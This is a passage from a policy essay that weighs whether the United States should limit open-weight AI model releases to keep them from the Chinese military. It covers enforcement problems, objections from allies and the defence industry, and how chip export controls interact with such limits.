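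MacCarthy's case is less convincing on enforcement. MacCarthy answers the objection that bad actors would download a banned model anyway by arguing that governments still outlaw guns and copyright infringement, and that most people would need a hosting site or cloud company that American law can reach. That is true of an American start-up or an ordinary criminal, but a PLA institute has its own computers and can get the file from a Chinese website. MacCarthy acknowledges that users outside American jurisdiction are the real difficulty and proposes cooperating with China to deal with them. Cooperation might work against criminals, but it would hardly stop the Chinese military from using a model it already had.

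### The case against limits

Opponents argue that the rest of the world will build on open models regardless of US policy. Another article on Just Security points out that most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to train a leading model, and predicts that shutting down American open development would send them to Chinese models without slowing China. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that rules penalising open models would give up leadership in them to other countries. Qwen's growth since 2024, which happened without any American restriction, supports this view.

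If China closed its models to foreigners, limits on US releases would drive fewer users to China than they would now, because there would be no new Chinese weights to switch to. Many users would then choose between an ageing Chinese model, a Chinese online service and an American one. The limits would still reduce US influence.

Limits on releases could also affect America's own defence. CSIS sees preliminary reasons to think open models could help the Pentagon buy from competing suppliers, run AI securely and try new uses. Lockheed Martin and other contractors had adapted Llama by 2024. A licensing system could exempt such contractors, but that would help only if AI developers still found it worthwhile to build models they could not publish. Tech Policy Press' *AI Export Controls Need a Touchup, Not an Overhaul* adds that allies who find American rules unpredictable may build their own alternatives.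 The June order gave them a reason to do so by cutting off allied customers without warning.

Some objections to open weights have nothing to do with export control. Dean Ball, who helped write the AI Action Plan, has called open weights "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in the most advanced models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that this misunderstands how markets create value, and calls for a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools can spread widely. If Ball is right, free American models slow American progress whether or not the PLA downloads them. American companies kept spending heavily on closed models in 2026 while strong free ones were available, but that doesn't settle the question, because nobody knows what they would have spent otherwise.

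### Chips and weights together

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work at "the right chokepoints". The last chokepoint for an American model is the moment before publication. The supply of chips is a better one for Chinese laboratories that train their own models, and Washington has continued to restrict it. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports a November 2026 rule that restricts sales of AI chips to third-party data centres in countries under American arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries.

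The case for limiting American releases gets stronger as chip controls become more effective. If a shortage of chips left Chinese laboratories behind American open models, even an approved PLA institute would gain something from each new American release. Delaying each release by the length of the American lead would remove that gain.
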